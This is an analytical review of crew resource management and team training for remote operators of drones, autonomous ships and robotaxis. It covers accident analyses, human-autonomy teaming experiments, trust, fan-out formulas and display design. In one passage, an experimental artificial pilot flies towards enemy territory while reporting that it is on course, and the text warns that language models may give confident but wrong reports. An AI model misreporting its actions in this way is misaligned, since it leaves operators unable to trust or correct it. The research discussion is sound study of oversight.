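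Neff then matched the errors to the topics in a CRM course. Decision errors and skill-based errors went under workload management and made up 31% of the score. Five factors went under teamwork and made up 39.5%: decision errors again, poor communication and coordination, routine rule-breaking, inadequate supervision, and failure to correct known problems. Neff concluded that the crews might have avoided the errors by applying CRM.

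The accidents support a modest version of this claim. At Nogales, in the second Seychelles crash and in Nevada, crews skipped checks that a colleague could have insisted on, and CRM is meant to encourage colleagues to do so.

The percentages add little. Neff reads the 18% as the probability that skill-based errors contributed to an accident, but it is a share of a score. Neff must have found skill-based errors in all four accidents, since they scored 77 points in total and one factor could score at most 25 points per accident. Decision errors count towards both workload management and teamwork, so adding those two percentages would count them twice. CRM also seems least suited to fixing the largest category. If pilots keep cutting off the fuel by accident, the obvious remedies are a different lever and more practice with the aircraft, and calling the problem workload management is a stretch.

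Matching an error to a topic shows only that a CRM course would have covered the subject, and four crashes can't show how many accidents the training would have prevented. Neff also cites an Indian study of five military drone accidents, in which loss of situation awareness ranked second among the causes and communication seventh. The pilots in that study had lost concentration during long periods of monitoring. Better teamwork might reduce that problem but probably wouldn't eliminate it.

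### The case for redesign

David Royo was chief of safety for drone and patrol aircraft operations at the agency that lost the Predator B at Nogales. In *Situational Resource Management*, Royo and Anthony (2014) argued that remote pilots need a new version of CRM, which they named after the pilot's awareness of a distant situation. A pilot who distrusts the automation in an ordinary aircraft can usually fly it by hand, but a remote pilot can't do this in the same sense because every command passes through a data link and software.

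Royo and Anthony wanted to change what remote crews practise, so that pilots' skills in managing the system and anticipating hazards count as much as their handling of the aircraft. Over a satellite link, a drone can take several seconds to respond, so the pilot has to act on what is about to happen. Looking to one side also takes time, because the pilot has to turn a camera or the whole aircraft. Royo and Anthony also wanted crews to treat automation as another crew member.

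The article is an opinion piece, with no syllabus and no test of the idea. It describes the differences well but doesn't show that they require a new discipline. CRM has expanded over the years to cover automation, error management and startle, so it could probably cover signal delay too. An exercise in which the aircraft responds three seconds late would be useful whether it was taught as CRM or as a new discipline.

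Spreading a crew over several sites and shifts is a bigger change. Neff expects large civilian drones to stay up for as long as 30 hours, with one crew handling take-off and landing and several others flying in between. A briefing at the start of the flight does little for the people on duty at the end, who may never have met those who planned it. CRM for these crews would have to give much more attention to handovers between shifts.

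A remote crew also can't send someone to check the equipment in person. One operator interviewed for Kirsty Lynch's doctoral thesis on autonomous ships, *Investigating decision-making in human-machine teams* (2025), gave the example of a sudden rise in engine temperature. On an ordinary ship, the officer on the bridge phones the engineer, who may find that only the sensor is broken. With nobody on board, the operator ashore has to work out from the data whether to believe the reading. Lynch therefore recommends giving operators several sources of information and training them to compare these.

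CRM has least to offer when one person supervises many machines. An operator with twelve drones has to choose which one to focus on, and a colleague at the next desk may be busy with twelve others. Managing workload then means moving machines between people. *Team cognition in remote maritime operations* (Josten, 2026) recommends teaching operators to notice when they have become a bottleneck and to ask for help before their performance drops. A cockpit course could teach operators to ask for help, but they would need new exercises to learn which drones to hand over and what to tell the person taking them.

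### Is automation a member of the team?

Royo and Anthony counted automation as crew because it can make mistakes and does work that a person used to do, so the crew should include it in their plans and checks. Lynch goes further, treating some systems as "machine teammates", and gives designers fairly concrete requirements: these systems should share their reasoning, warn of hazards early, detect the operator's errors and offer to take over tasks.

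The comparison fails when the crew needs a function that nobody built into the software. Most control software can't take a new request, such as calling out the fuel every ten minutes, or explain on demand what it is doing. At Nogales, the system didn't display a message when a console froze, so the pilot had to guess whether the second console was working. Software that converses in ordinary language would remove part of this objection, but its answers would help only if they correctly described what the system was doing.

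Josten describes studies in which teams of people and software coordinated less well than all-human teams when something unexpected happened, partly because the software didn't anticipate what its partners would need. The main studies date from 2018 and 2019, and newer software may do better. In another experiment, people who believed their human partner was an AI rated the team's shared thinking lower, although the overlap in how the partners understood the task had not changed significantly. So calling something an artificial teammate may affect how people work with it, whatever its abilities.

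Calling an autonomous system a "team member" is useful when designers decide what it should tell its operator, or when a crew decides who will check its output, but it is a poor guide to responsibility. If an autopilot misses a hazard, a debriefing won't correct it, and the people who designed it, chose it and were supposed to supervise it are still accountable for the result.

Designers can build some CRM habits into software without settling this dispute. One proposal after the Nogales crash was to block the transfer of control whenever the levers on the two consoles did not match. The software would cross-check the settings as a colleague would, even when the pilot was in a hurry. The NTSB could not judge whether the change worked because it had not received the design details. Lynch watched drone software that checked landing waypoints and showed the operator which values to correct.

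More ambitious systems are designed to act like a colleague who steps in when someone is overloaded. Josten describes a design for navy ships that would adjust its support, from manual to fully automated, based on its estimate of the operator's workload and intentions. This is riskier than comparing two levers, because the estimate could be wrong. The software might take over a task that the operator was about to finish, or hand one back at a bad moment.

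### Lynch's behavioural markers

Lynch wanted behavioural markers, like those CRM assessors use, for how people who supervise autonomous ships deal with the software and with each other. Lynch started with 79 markers based on systems already used in shipping, aviation, medicine, drilling, rail and firefighting, and asked whether each one made sense for a person working with a machine.

Lynch counted 38 markers that applied unchanged, 14 that needed rewording and 27 that did not apply. Lynch also added nine markers, mostly about trust, such as whether the operator evaluates a recommendation before accepting or rejecting it and checks more than one source.

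Lynch mostly kept the markers about thinking and dropped those about dealing with people. Lynch kept all 36 markers for decision-making, adaptability and situation awareness and reworded only five, but kept just two of the 17 for leadership. All seven markers about setting a good team atmosphere were dropped because software has no feelings for an operator to consider. Lynch also dropped half of the 18 communication markers.

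Lynch also asked which markers a machine could show towards a person. For example, a good system detects that the operator is overloaded and suggests taking back some tasks. These markers are for designers and equipment evaluators rather than trainers.

Two experts who had helped train operators of autonomous ships reviewed the markers. They had 23 and 14 years of experience at sea or in related work, and each had spent several hundred hours with autonomous vessels. Access to autonomous ships was limited, so Lynch then filmed two one-hour sessions of drone test flights. In one session, three operators each flew a drone. In the other, one operator flew a drone while a colleague handled its payload. A supervisor attended both sessions.

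The operators showed 38% of the behavioural markers for dealing with a machine, and the software showed 24% of those for dealing with a person. Operators showed these behaviours 58 times, and 27 of those instances were gathering information. Almost everything the software did was communication, such as acknowledging an instruction. Neither the operators nor the software showed any backup behaviour, which means helping a partner that is overloaded or has reached its limits.

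This is an early test. The flights were routine, so an observer would hardly expect to see a rescue, and the markers that went unseen may still be useful in an emergency. But emergencies are when an assessor would most want to rely on them. The sessions also show only that some of the behaviours occur, not that crews who show more of them are safer. To test that, researchers would have to rate crews during simulated failures and compare the ratings with how well the crews coped.

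Lynch suggests that the markers could inform a version of bridge resource management for remote operators. But the thesis ranks training last among the ways to make an operation safer, after improvements to the system itself. If the software gives operators the right information at the right time, they need less training in how to compensate for missing information.

### Josten's review of the research

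Josten's review, published on 2 October 2026, is the most recent attempt to collect research on teams in remote ship operations. A search of three databases returned 162 records, and the final selection included 51 publications from 2010 to 2025. Many came from fields such as submarines, nuclear power and aviation, because there was little research on remote shipping. Only 12 dealt with remote collaboration or with teams that combine people and autonomous systems.

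The review supports the idea that a team's awareness depends on how members exchange information as well as on what each of them knows. But more talking isn't necessarily better. Teams in simulated submarine control rooms talked less but completed more of their tasks when seated in an inward-facing circle, so scoring them by the number of messages would have underrated them.

Josten advises trainers to focus less on individual performance and more on how teams share information and coordinate. Courses should include debriefings and clear decision points for switching automation on and off. They should also teach operators to regain situational awareness after relying on automation for a long time. Traditional CRM barely covers this last skill, which would be useful to a navigator ashore who has watched an autopilot for three hours.

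The advice is sensible, but there is little evidence for it. For the shift towards team training, Josten cites three studies from nuclear control rooms, none of which tested a team course against an alternative. One compared types of display, and the other two measured situation awareness. The evidence for debriefing is better, although it comes from research on teams in general. Josten selected and coded the publications alone, discussing unclear cases with colleagues, and could not obtain the full text of 16 that might have qualified.

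The review doesn't count how many of the 51 publications tested training on remote ship crews. But Josten calls for researchers to first compare how remote and traditional crews think and communicate, and then test debriefing, cross-training and adaptive automation in maritime teams that include autonomous systems. These recommendations suggest that good studies of this kind don't exist yet, so any CRM course for remote ship operators today relies mainly on evidence from other jobs.

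### Skill by skill

The table shows which CRM skills suit a remote crew. Most entries are judgements based on how the jobs differ, because few researchers have tested these skills separately in remote crews.

| Skill | Verdict | Why | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speaking up to a colleague | Transfers as it is | Remote staff also hesitate to contradict someone senior | Mainly cockpit experience |
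| Using checklists and cross-checking | Transfers as it is | A second person can catch a skipped step | Nogales and two of the other crashes studied by Neff |
| Making decisions | Transfers as it is | Operators still have to compare options and review the result | Lynch kept all 13 markers, 12 of them unchanged |
| Adapting a plan | Transfers as it is | Conditions change whether or not anyone is on board | Lynch kept all eight markers unchanged |
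| Communicating | Transfers if changed | Colleagues may be looking at different machines, so a message has to say which one it concerns | Josten's submarine example shows that less talk can work better |
| Situation awareness | Transfers if changed | The crew relies on screens and must judge whether the data is current and correct | Lynch reworded four of 15 markers |
| Managing workload | Transfers if changed | Work moves between machines, sites and shifts | Josten's advice on bottlenecks, not yet tested in remote ship crews |
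| Threat and error management | Transfers if changed | Lost links and frozen consoles join bad weather and broken parts | Nogales |
| Leading people | Transfers if changed | Everyone must know who commands each machine, including during a transfer | Nogales, where nobody took charge of the checklist |
| Watching and helping colleagues | Transfers if changed | Overload is harder to see from another site | Lynch saw no backup behaviour, but only during routine flights |
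| Reading gestures and posture between sites | Does not transfer | A voice link doesn't carry them | Josten cites evidence that losing face-to-face contact harms team performance |
| Setting a good atmosphere with software | Does not transfer | Better morale won't improve an autopilot | Lynch dropped all seven markers |
| Asking software for its reasons | Does not transfer | Training can't create an answer that the designers left out | At Nogales, no message explained the freeze |

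Some of these judgments depend on the job. A Reaper crew sitting side by side can still use gestures and keeps many of the other advantages of a cockpit. A robotaxi agent who answers a question in a few seconds has little chance to use teamwork skills, unless the request turns into an emergency and the agent has to call a supervisor or the police.

### Handing over control between two stations

A handover uses most of these skills in a few minutes. Suppose Ana is flying a large drone from Arizona and is about to pass it to Ben, whose station is in another state. They can talk, but neither can see the other's console.

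They start with a briefing, as a cockpit crew would. Ana covers the fuel, the weather and the plan, then adds what only a remote crew needs: the signal delay, what the autopilot is holding, any recent faults, and what the drone will do if it loses contact. The lost-contact plan is easy to forget because someone else may have set it hours earlier. At Nogales, the pilot who set up the flight had entered an initial lost-link altitude of 9,000 feet, although the procedure called for a climb to 15,000. The NTSB found that pilots there didn't know what path the drone would take at first if the link failed.

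Next they match the controls. Ben and Ana aren't in the same room, so he can't see her levers and she has to read out each position. Ben then sets his own lever and says what his console now shows. If he only replied "matched", Ana couldn't tell whether he had moved the right lever. This is ordinary closed-loop communication, but with more detail than two people side by side would need. Software should also compare the settings and block the transfer if they differ.

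Ben needs to put the flight and engine readings on his main screen before he takes over. At Nogales, the camera console didn't normally show these readings on its main screen, so the most important warning was harder to find when the pilot moved to that seat. Once Ben is ready, Ana tells him that he has control and he confirms it. Both check which station is commanding the drone, because a misunderstanding could leave two people sending commands or nobody flying.

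Ana should stay to watch the drone's height and engine while Ben makes a small change of course, allows for the delay and checks that the drone responds. The Nogales checklist required pilots in both seats, ready to switch back, for much the same reason. A supervisor could later replay the recording to check what information reached Ben. Josten describes research in which teams that passed on more of the critical information also had better awareness and more successful missions, though this doesn't prove that the handovers caused the success.

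An unplanned handover is harder than a planned one. If Ana's console freezes, she may not know whether the readings she is giving Ben are still correct, and the software may be unable to compare the levers. The two stations should practise this case separately from planned handovers, with a short checklist and a third person to read it. A frozen console doesn't necessarily put the aircraft in immediate danger, though the crew may be tempted to rush. At Nogales, the autopilot had been holding the drone's height, speed and heading, according to the NTSB, so the crew probably had time to read the checklist's five items.

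## What have experiments on team training for drone crews found?

Most experiments on training drone crews as teams come from one research group, led by Nancy Cooke at Arizona State University. The group began working with a simulated drone in 1997 and had run ten major studies by 2016. In an experiment, researchers can train two sets of crews differently and put both through the same emergency, which is impossible with an accident like the one at Nogales. But most participants were students, and they learned the job in an hour or two.

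### One photograph, three people

The simulator imitates the ground station of a Predator drone, and the crew's job is to photograph targets on the ground. The navigator plans the route and knows the speed and height limits around each target. The pilot flies the aircraft, and the photographer sets the camera and takes the pictures. Each has information the others lack, so nobody can do the job alone.

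For each target, the navigator tells the pilot where to go and what limits apply. The pilot and the photographer then agree on a speed and height that are within those limits and suit the camera. After taking the picture, the photographer tells the others whether it is good enough, and the crew either moves on or tries again. The researchers call this sequence information, negotiation and feedback.

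A mission lasts up to 40 minutes and usually has 11 to 13 targets. A crew starts each target with 1,000 points and loses one for every second the drone spends close to it, and another 200 if it misses the photograph. A crew that spends a minute near a target agreeing on a height therefore loses 60 points, even if the picture is perfect. The researchers give each mission an overall score out of 1,000 that accounts for missed targets and time spent with an alarm showing.

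Crews originally talked over an intercom, but the group later switched to text chat. *Synthetic Teammates as Team Players* (Cooke, Demir and McNeese, 2016), a report for the US Navy, compared the two in 20 crews. Recipients took an average of 10.5 seconds to open a typed message. Crews using voice scored higher in every mission, but the difference was small enough that it could have been due to chance.

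### Learning each other's jobs, or practising with something broken

Crews usually learn by procedural training, in which they practise the standard sequence until it becomes routine. In cross-training, they also learn each other's jobs, so the navigator finds out why the photographer keeps asking for a lower altitude. In perturbation training, the instructor disrupts the crew's normal way of working while they are still learning, for instance by cutting the link between the navigator and the pilot so that the navigator has to pass the route through the photographer.

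*Training Adaptive Teams* (Gorman, Cooke and Amazeen, 2010) compared practice with disruptions, cross-training and procedural training. The crews flew nine missions, three of which tested how well they coped with new situations. Crews who had practised with disruptions did significantly better than the others in two of the three tests. Cross-trained crews learned more about each other's work and had the highest average score in the remaining test. Crews with procedural training adapted least well.

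All the crew members in that experiment were human. The result suggests that knowing a colleague's job helps less than having practised getting information to that colleague in several ways. It also fits an earlier finding by Gorman, Cooke and colleagues (2006), who concluded in *Changes in team composition after a break* that mixing up the members of a crew can make it more adaptable, though its performance drops briefly. A remote operation centre with rotating shifts mixes its crews anyway, but that drop would be unwelcome during an emergency.

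### An expert in the pilot's seat

The group also tried replacing the human pilot with a program, built by US Air Force researchers, that flew the simulated drone and took part in the chat. It had a vocabulary of 58,000 words, but the other crew members still needed a sheet of phrases it could interpret. *Teaming With a Synthetic Teammate* (McNeese, Demir and colleagues, 2018) compared three types of crew, and the Navy report gives detailed figures.

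Thirty crews took part. The pilot was the software in ten crews, a novice in another ten, and a researcher who knew the task well in the remaining ten. The researcher followed a script, asking for information in good time and passing it on promptly. The other two members of every crew were novices.

| Pilot | Average mission score | Average score per target | Status updates sent |
|---|---|---|---|
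| Software | 293 | 820 | 14.9 |
| Novice | 249 | 866 | 19.3 |
| Expert | 398 | 939 | 25.5 |

Crews with an expert pilot did best on both scores. When something unexpected happened, such as a new target appearing partway through a mission, their odds of handling it successfully were about four times those of crews with a novice pilot. Crews with a software pilot did about as well as novice crews over a whole mission, since the gap between the scores of 293 and 249 could be chance, but they handled individual targets less efficiently. In four missions, the software stopped interacting with its crew, and the researchers had to estimate the missing scores.

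Cooke and colleagues thought the expert had trained the others without explicitly teaching them. Demir, McNeese and Cooke (2019), in *The Evolution of Human-Autonomy Teams in Remotely Piloted Aircraft Systems Operations*, call this effect entrainment, in which one member's communication habits gradually change everyone else's. They found that crews with the software pilot settled into a rigid pattern of messages, crews with a novice pilot were less stable, and crews with the expert fell in between and performed best.

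However, the expert flew every mission, so part of the improvement came from having a better pilot. Some of the extra status updates were presumably the expert's own. To find out whether the novices had learned anything, the researchers needed to see whether the good habits lasted without the expert.

### Equipment failures and failures of judgement

In *The Impact of Training on Human–Autonomy Team Communications and Trust Calibration*, Johnson, Demir and colleagues (2021) did almost exactly that, but also added a second kind of training for comparison and tested crews on two types of failure.

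The researchers use "automation failure" to mean a fault in the equipment, such as a blank screen or a broken link. The frozen console at Nogales would count as one. In an autonomy failure, the equipment works but the artificial pilot misunderstands a message or makes a bad decision. The robotaxis that stopped for a school bus and then drove on because of a software fault made a similar mistake.

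| Type | What went wrong | What the crew had to do |
|---|---|---|
| Automation | The photographer lost the flight data | Read it out from someone else's screen |
| Automation | The pilot lost the flight data | Send the readings to the pilot |
| Automation | The photographer could not send messages to the pilot | Pass them through the navigator |
| Automation | Every screen went off, then came back on | Agree the settings for the target early |
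| Autonomy | The pilot kept asking for information it had already received | Keep sending it until the pilot understood |
| Autonomy | The pilot used the wrong speed and height | Keep sending the right ones |
| Autonomy | The pilot flew towards enemy territory while reporting that it was on course | Warn an intelligence contact outside the crew |

The crew had 5.5 to 10 minutes to deal with each failure and also had to get a good photograph. An eighth failure combined both types, and the researchers left it out of the analysis.

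### A hidden human and three kinds of training

Johnson and colleagues recruited 60 people aged 18 to 33 from the university and the surrounding area and formed 30 crews, each with a navigator and a photographer. The researchers told the crews that the pilot was a computer program with limited language skills, but it was actually a researcher in another room who followed a script. This set-up, known as a Wizard of Oz experiment, let them produce the same failures for every crew without building software that failed on cue.

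Each crew spent about seven hours at the laboratory. They studied slides for half an hour, flew a 40-minute training mission with a researcher guiding them, and then flew five more missions. The first of those five had no failures, and the other four had two each. Ten crews received each kind of training.

Control training covered the controls, the three roles and the normal sequence of messages.

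In coordination training, the slides also encouraged crews to share essential information. During the training mission, the pilot set an example by waiting 20 seconds instead of 60 before sending or requesting information about a target. The pilot did not lecture about teamwork and returned to the standard script after the training.

Trust calibration training was meant to give crews realistic expectations of the artificial pilot. Crews learned from slides that the pilot was "still in development" and made mistakes, and that they should be persistent with it. In the training mission, the pilot was slow to reply, and the researcher told the crew to resend the message because the pilot might be malfunctioning.

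Johnson and colleagues based their predictions on an earlier experiment, in which they had compared the three most effective crews with the three least effective. Crews had needed quick information sharing to overcome equipment failures and persistence to overcome the pilot's own failures. The researchers therefore expected coordination training to help with automation failures and trust calibration training to help with autonomy failures.

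### The reverse of the prediction

Crews with coordination training, crews with trust calibration training and control crews overcame automation failures at similar rates (p = .853). Crews with coordination training were more likely than control crews to overcome autonomy failures (p = .024), but trust calibration training did not noticeably help with these.

The failures listed in the table may explain this result. A crew could deal with two of the three autonomy failures by repeatedly sending the right information, and crews with coordination training had learned to send information readily. Automation failures often required crews to send information by an unusual route, such as from the photographer to the navigator and then to the pilot, but they had practised only the normal route in coordination training. Johnson and colleagues offer much the same explanation, which is plausible, although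 they arrived at it after seeing the results.

If they are right, perturbation training should help more with equipment failures, because crews practise finding other routes. Johnson and colleagues developed coordination training as an alternative to perturbation training but did not compare the two experimentally. A remote operation centre could reasonably use both, since its operators will encounter both broken links and software that misinterprets their instructions.

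The coordination crews also worked faster than the control crews, scoring better on individual targets (p = .007). They were not clearly faster than the crews with trust calibration training (p = .160).

### Counting offers and requests

The researchers measured communication by sorting messages into offers of information and requests for it. A pilot who writes "I am at 2500 feet now" is offering information, as is a navigator who suggests slowing down or plans for a later target. Requests include questions about what a colleague is doing and repeated requests for the same thing. The researchers divided the number of offers by the number of requests to get what they call the anticipation ratio. A high ratio suggests that crew members provide information before anyone asks.

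Suppose a crew sends 20 status updates, six suggestions and four plans during one mission, which makes 30 offers. Its members also ask eight questions and repeat two requests, which count as ten requests. The ratio of offers to requests is 3. Ten more offers would raise it to 4. It would also be 4 with only 12 offers and three requests, although the crew members would then be telling each other much less. The ratio also doesn't show whether the information was correct or useful.

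Crews with coordination training had a higher ratio than both control crews (p = .030) and crews with trust calibration training (p = .006). *Training and Verbal Communications in Human-Autonomy Teaming under Degraded Conditions* (Johnson, Demir and colleagues, 2020), an earlier conference paper apparently on the same experiment, reports that the coordination crews offered information more often, while all three groups asked for it about equally often. So the coaching increased offers rather than just reducing requests.

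The conference paper also reports that the extra offers seemed to become less frequent over time. The 2021 article describes the effects of the training as lasting, which here means until the end of the same day. Its analysis found no clear change in the differences between the groups from mission to mission.

### Steadier trust, but no better performance

Researchers had good reasons to try managing crews' expectations. In an experiment that Cooke and colleagues describe, half of the 20 crews believed their pilot was software, although every pilot was a human participant. These crews rated the pilot as a better teammate and were keener to work with it again. But high expectations can lead to disappointment. In *Understanding the Role of Trust in Human-Autonomy Teaming*, McNeese, Demir and colleagues followed 22 crews through ten missions with failures and found that trust in the supposedly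 artificial pilot fell over time. The weakest crews trusted it least, although their poor results may have caused the mistrust rather than the other way round.

Johnson and colleagues asked crews how much they agreed with the statement "I trusted the pilot" after the first and last missions. Crews with trust calibration training gave similar answers both times. After the last mission, they reported more trust in the pilot than the control crews (p = .002) and slightly more than the coordination crews (p = .049). The groups did not differ significantly on a longer questionnaire about the pilot's ability, integrity and good intentions.

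Trust can stay steady without being well judged. The pilot kept making mistakes, so some loss of trust may have been sensible. To show that the training had calibrated trust, the researchers would have needed to compare the crews' expectations with how often the pilot failed.

The steadier trust also gave crews no practical advantage, perhaps because only the pilot could fly the drone. A crew that lost confidence in the pilot could only keep sending messages or give up. Trust matters more when a remote operator can stop a vehicle or reject its plan. The training was also rather mild. Its one practice failure was a slow reply, whereas trainees in Bahner's experiment, discussed earlier, practised with an assistant that missed real faults.

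In *Assessing Communication and Trust in an AI Teammate*, Bhatti, Demir and colleagues (2021) found that when things went wrong in the same kind of simulated mission, the two human crew members trusted each other more and offered each other more information. Trust and offers of information between the humans and the supposed AI both declined. Such a crew may stop giving the software information when it matters most. Coordination training seems to counter this habit.

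### How much these results can support

The result on autonomy failures is promising but fragile, and it comes from only ten crews per group and three failures. In earlier work, the researchers classed the hijacked pilot as a cyberattack, not an autonomy failure. Classifying it that way here might have changed the result.

The study also made many comparisons, which increases the chance that at least one will look significant by luck. Its six main outcomes were the two types of failure, speed, the anticipation ratio and the two measures of trust. A strict correction would divide the usual threshold of .05 by six and accept only p-values below about .008. Of the overall tests, only the one for the single trust question (p = .005) would pass, which rules out those for autonomy failures (.036), speed (.041) and the ratio (.016). This correction is probably too harsh for such closely related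 outcomes, but it shows how much the main finding needs to be replicated.

Another weakness of the speed result is that the analysis appears to treat every target as separate evidence, although a slow crew will tend to be slow at most of its targets. This can make a difference between the groups look more certain than it is. There are also small discrepancies in the published statistics, which imply 33 crews for the ratio and 28 for trust, although 30 took part.

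The experiment could also have missed real benefits, and Johnson and colleagues acknowledge that it may have had too few crews to detect some effects. They calculated that 27 crews would give them an 80% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect, so they could easily have missed a smaller one.

Participants may also not have believed the pilot was artificial. In the experiment where half the crews were meant to think a human pilot was software, 90% of the navigators and photographers in those crews said yes when later asked if they had ever suspected a human. The question may have planted the idea, and Johnson's scripted pilot may have been more convincing as software. But people who suspect that the pilot is human may be more patient with its mistakes than with a machine's.

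The biggest difference between these experiments and remote operators' work is that the navigator and photographer worked with automation rather than supervising it. They were the pilot's peers, had their own work to do, stayed with one aircraft and could not take over the controls. A navigator ashore who has to notice when an autopilot is going wrong has a different job. Remote assistance is a closer match, because the operator gives information to a machine that selects its own actions and may misinterpret it. Even so, a robotaxi agent who deals with each car for seconds has little time to pick up good habits from it.

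### Newer experiments

More recent work has focused on measuring how crews adapt. In *Dynamical Measurement of Team Resilience*, Grimm, Gorman and colleagues reanalysed two experiments from the same simulator, one of which involved training in coordination and trust calibration. They combined 39 signals from the chat, the controls and the aircraft, recorded every second, to measure how quickly a crew changed its pattern of activity after a failure. The timing of these changes was consistently related to how efficiently crews photographed targets. Instructors could eventually use this measure to spot a struggling crew during an exercise, but the correlation doesn't show that teaching crews to adapt faster would improve their work.

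*Perturbation Training for Human-Robot Teams* extends practice under disruption to teams in which both the people and the robot learn. This could help remote crews, since a software update might undo habits they have practised for months. A more recent simulated-drone study, *Different Methods of Team Adaptation in Response to Uncertainty* (2025), looked at how three-person crews cope with a disruptive teammate, but it did not compare training methods.

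Trials of team training with professional drone crews or with today's AI agents are hard to find. The artificial teammate in the Navy report was a real program, but it dates from 2016 or earlier and its human teammates had to use set phrases. A modern language model can process ordinary messages, so it would probably repeat its requests for information far less often. It might instead give a fluent and confident report that is wrong, as the hijacked pilot did. Catching that mistake would require someone to check the report against the instruments, not just send information sooner.

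## What support do operators need besides training?

In most of those experiments, a crew of three shared one drone, but companies that run drones, ships and robotaxis usually want one person to supervise many machines. Whether that is safe depends partly on training, but also on how many machines each person is assigned, what the screens show and how the employer organises the work.

### How many machines can one person supervise?

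Researchers call the number of machines that one person can handle the fan-out. Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, a 2004 paper on simulated search robots, related it to how long a robot works usefully on its own and how long each intervention takes. A widely used version of the formula is:

machines = NT / IT + 1

Neglect time (NT) is how long the operator can leave a machine alone before its performance drops too far. Interaction time (IT) is how long each intervention takes. If a drone can fly alone for 10 minutes and each intervention takes 2 minutes, the operator can deal with five other drones before the first needs attention again, for a total of six.

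Six is an upper limit, because the formula assumes that the operator notices every problem immediately and never has two at once. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) added waiting time to the bottom of the fraction. If each intervention takes 3 more minutes while the operator finishes with another drone, notices this one and works out what is going on, the operator can manage only 10 / (2 + 3) + 1 = 3 drones.

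Cummings and Mitchell measured delays when 12 people, most with military or flying experience, each supervised four simulated drones on an attack mission. Operators lost an average of 35 seconds to queues and 264 seconds to problems they hadn't noticed. Including these delays cut the predicted number of drones one person could supervise by 36% to 67%, depending on the software version. Only three people used each version, so the exact percentages are uncertain. The main cause of delay matters for staffing because a second operator can shorten a queue but may not notice what the first one missed.

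Neglect time is also hard to measure. Olsen and Wood first measured it by leaving simulated robots alone until they reached a goal or got stuck, which gave figures that were much too high. In practice, people redirected a robot early when they saw it heading for a dead end, and they gave it short, easy goals because they didn't trust it with longer ones. *Fan-Out Revisited* (2025) therefore separates how long a machine can manage alone from how long its operator thinks it can. In a test of this approach, the two most common older models overestimated fan-out. If the operator in the example believed that each drone needed attention every 4 minutes, the formula would give three drones instead of six, even with no waiting.

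### When several machines need help at once

Suppose an operator supervises ten machines that each need 2 minutes of attention an hour. The operator is busy for only 20 minutes of each hour, and the simple formula gives a limit of 58 / 2 + 1, or 30 machines, so supervising ten looks easy.

Each machine has a 1 in 30 chance of needing help at any given moment. If the machines need help independently of each other, none of the ten needs it about 71% of the time, and exactly one does about 25% of the time. At least two need help together the other 4% of the time, or about two and a half minutes an hour. With 21 machines, the overlap rises to about 15%, and the operator is busy 70% of the time. Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which performance dropped significantly beyond that level. With 30 machines, the formula's limit, the operator would have no spare time.

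In practice, machines often need help for the same reason, such as a storm or a mobile network failure, so all ten may call within a minute. If each call still takes 2 minutes, the last machine waits 18. Such events are rare and hardly change the monthly average, so a manager who sets staffing by average demand will have too few people on duty when one happens. A better starting point is how long each machine can safely wait. A robotaxi parked at the kerb may be able to wait 18 minutes, but a drone with ten minutes of battery left can't, unless it can land by itself.

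### Ratios in simulators and in service

The US programme ASSURE, a group of universities that does drone research for the FAA, modelled one person supervising up to 100 delivery drones. According to ASSURE's *Establish Pilot Proficiency Requirements* (2022), the supervisor's workload rose with the number of drones and with how many took off at once, though many of the effects were small. The researchers concluded that highly autonomous drones would let one person supervise more of them at a lower workload.

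The supervisor in this study was a computer model. The project had planned trials with people but dropped them in 2021 to do more modelling. The model covered only cruise flight and three of the more than 30 kinds of unexpected event the team had described: a lost control link, an emergency in the airspace and a mid-air collision. It didn't cover two events at once or one event leading to another, so the study can't show whether a supervisor with 100 drones would cope with a storm.

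ASSURE's second model was much less encouraging. Its supervisor managed a small team of drones that lit controlled fires along a ridge and watched the results, and was often overloaded with only four drones. The researchers suspected that this was too pessimistic, but the difference between 100 and four shows how much the number of drones one person can supervise depends on the job. Similarly, DroneLife (2026) reports that research from a July 2025 meeting at NASA's Langley centre found that the amount of communication required affected workload and performance more than the number of drones did.

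NASA researchers at Langley ran simulations with human supervisors, who said they could deal with only one problem at a time. When they saw still pictures of a screen for ten aircraft, they worried that the amount of information would divide their attention too much. The researchers concluded that going from four aircraft to ten would "fundamentally change the task" and probably require a new interface, Aerospace America reports. One consultant took this to mean that four was the practical limit, but Michael Politowicz, one of the researchers, said the limit depends on what the operator has to do.

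Mobility Engineering Technology's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100 Unmanned Autonomous Vehicles* describes a military study in which one person supervised 100 ground and air robots in an urban area, and researchers estimated when that person had too much or too little to do. Giving orders to a swarm as a group is a different job from supervising 100 separate deliveries, so the two figures of 100 aren't comparable.

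| Setting | Machines per person | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Small commercial drones in the US | 1 | Legal limit without a waiver |
| Chinese robotaxis | About 3 | Former rule, since loosened |
| NASA Langley simulations | 4, with doubts about 10 | Operators' opinions and researchers' judgement |
| Waymo, February 2026 | About 43 | Company staffing figures |
| ASSURE delivery drones | Up to 100 | Computer model |

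The Chinese figure comes from Human Progress (2026), which attributes the rule to worries about safety and taxi drivers' jobs. Waymo's ratio is much higher partly because its agents answer requests and don't watch the cars.

Waymo's figures also give a rough upper limit on how much help its cars get. About 70 agents on duty around the clock provide about 11,760 hours of work a week. Waymo says its cars were giving more than 400,000 rides a week, so the average is less than 1.8 minutes of agent time per ride, even if the agents were never idle. This average doesn't show how long a car waits when many others need help at the same time.

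### What the screens should show

Remote operators need instruments adapted for use ashore, even if they already know those on a ship's bridge. *Design Principles for Human–Autonomy Interaction in the Maritime Domain* (Saghafian, Park and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2018 study in which people monitored six cargo ships remotely with standard electronic charts, radar and camera feeds. These unadapted tools reduced situation awareness, slowed decisions and made people more likely to defer to the automation. Participants also found it hard to verify what they saw, since they couldn't check the radar by looking out of a window.

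Operators also need the automation to show what it is doing, why, and what it will do next, which designers call transparency. In a 2025 simulator study that Saghafian and colleagues review, nautical students and licensed navigators used a collision-avoidance system that displayed its reasoning in labels, diagrams and simulations. The explanations improved their awareness, especially their ability to foresee events, but too much explanation sometimes made people passive. Perhaps a full explanation looks like a completed check, so operators see no need to do their own.

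One remedy is to vary how much the system explains. *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human–Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (Zhang, Xu and Guedes Soares, 2025) proposes software that estimates the operator's state and adjusts what it explains and when. In the 100 studies reviewed, unsafe human actions were concentrated in handovers and emergencies, when people have least time to read. Adjusting explanations this way makes sense, but it adds another automated judgement that could be wrong.

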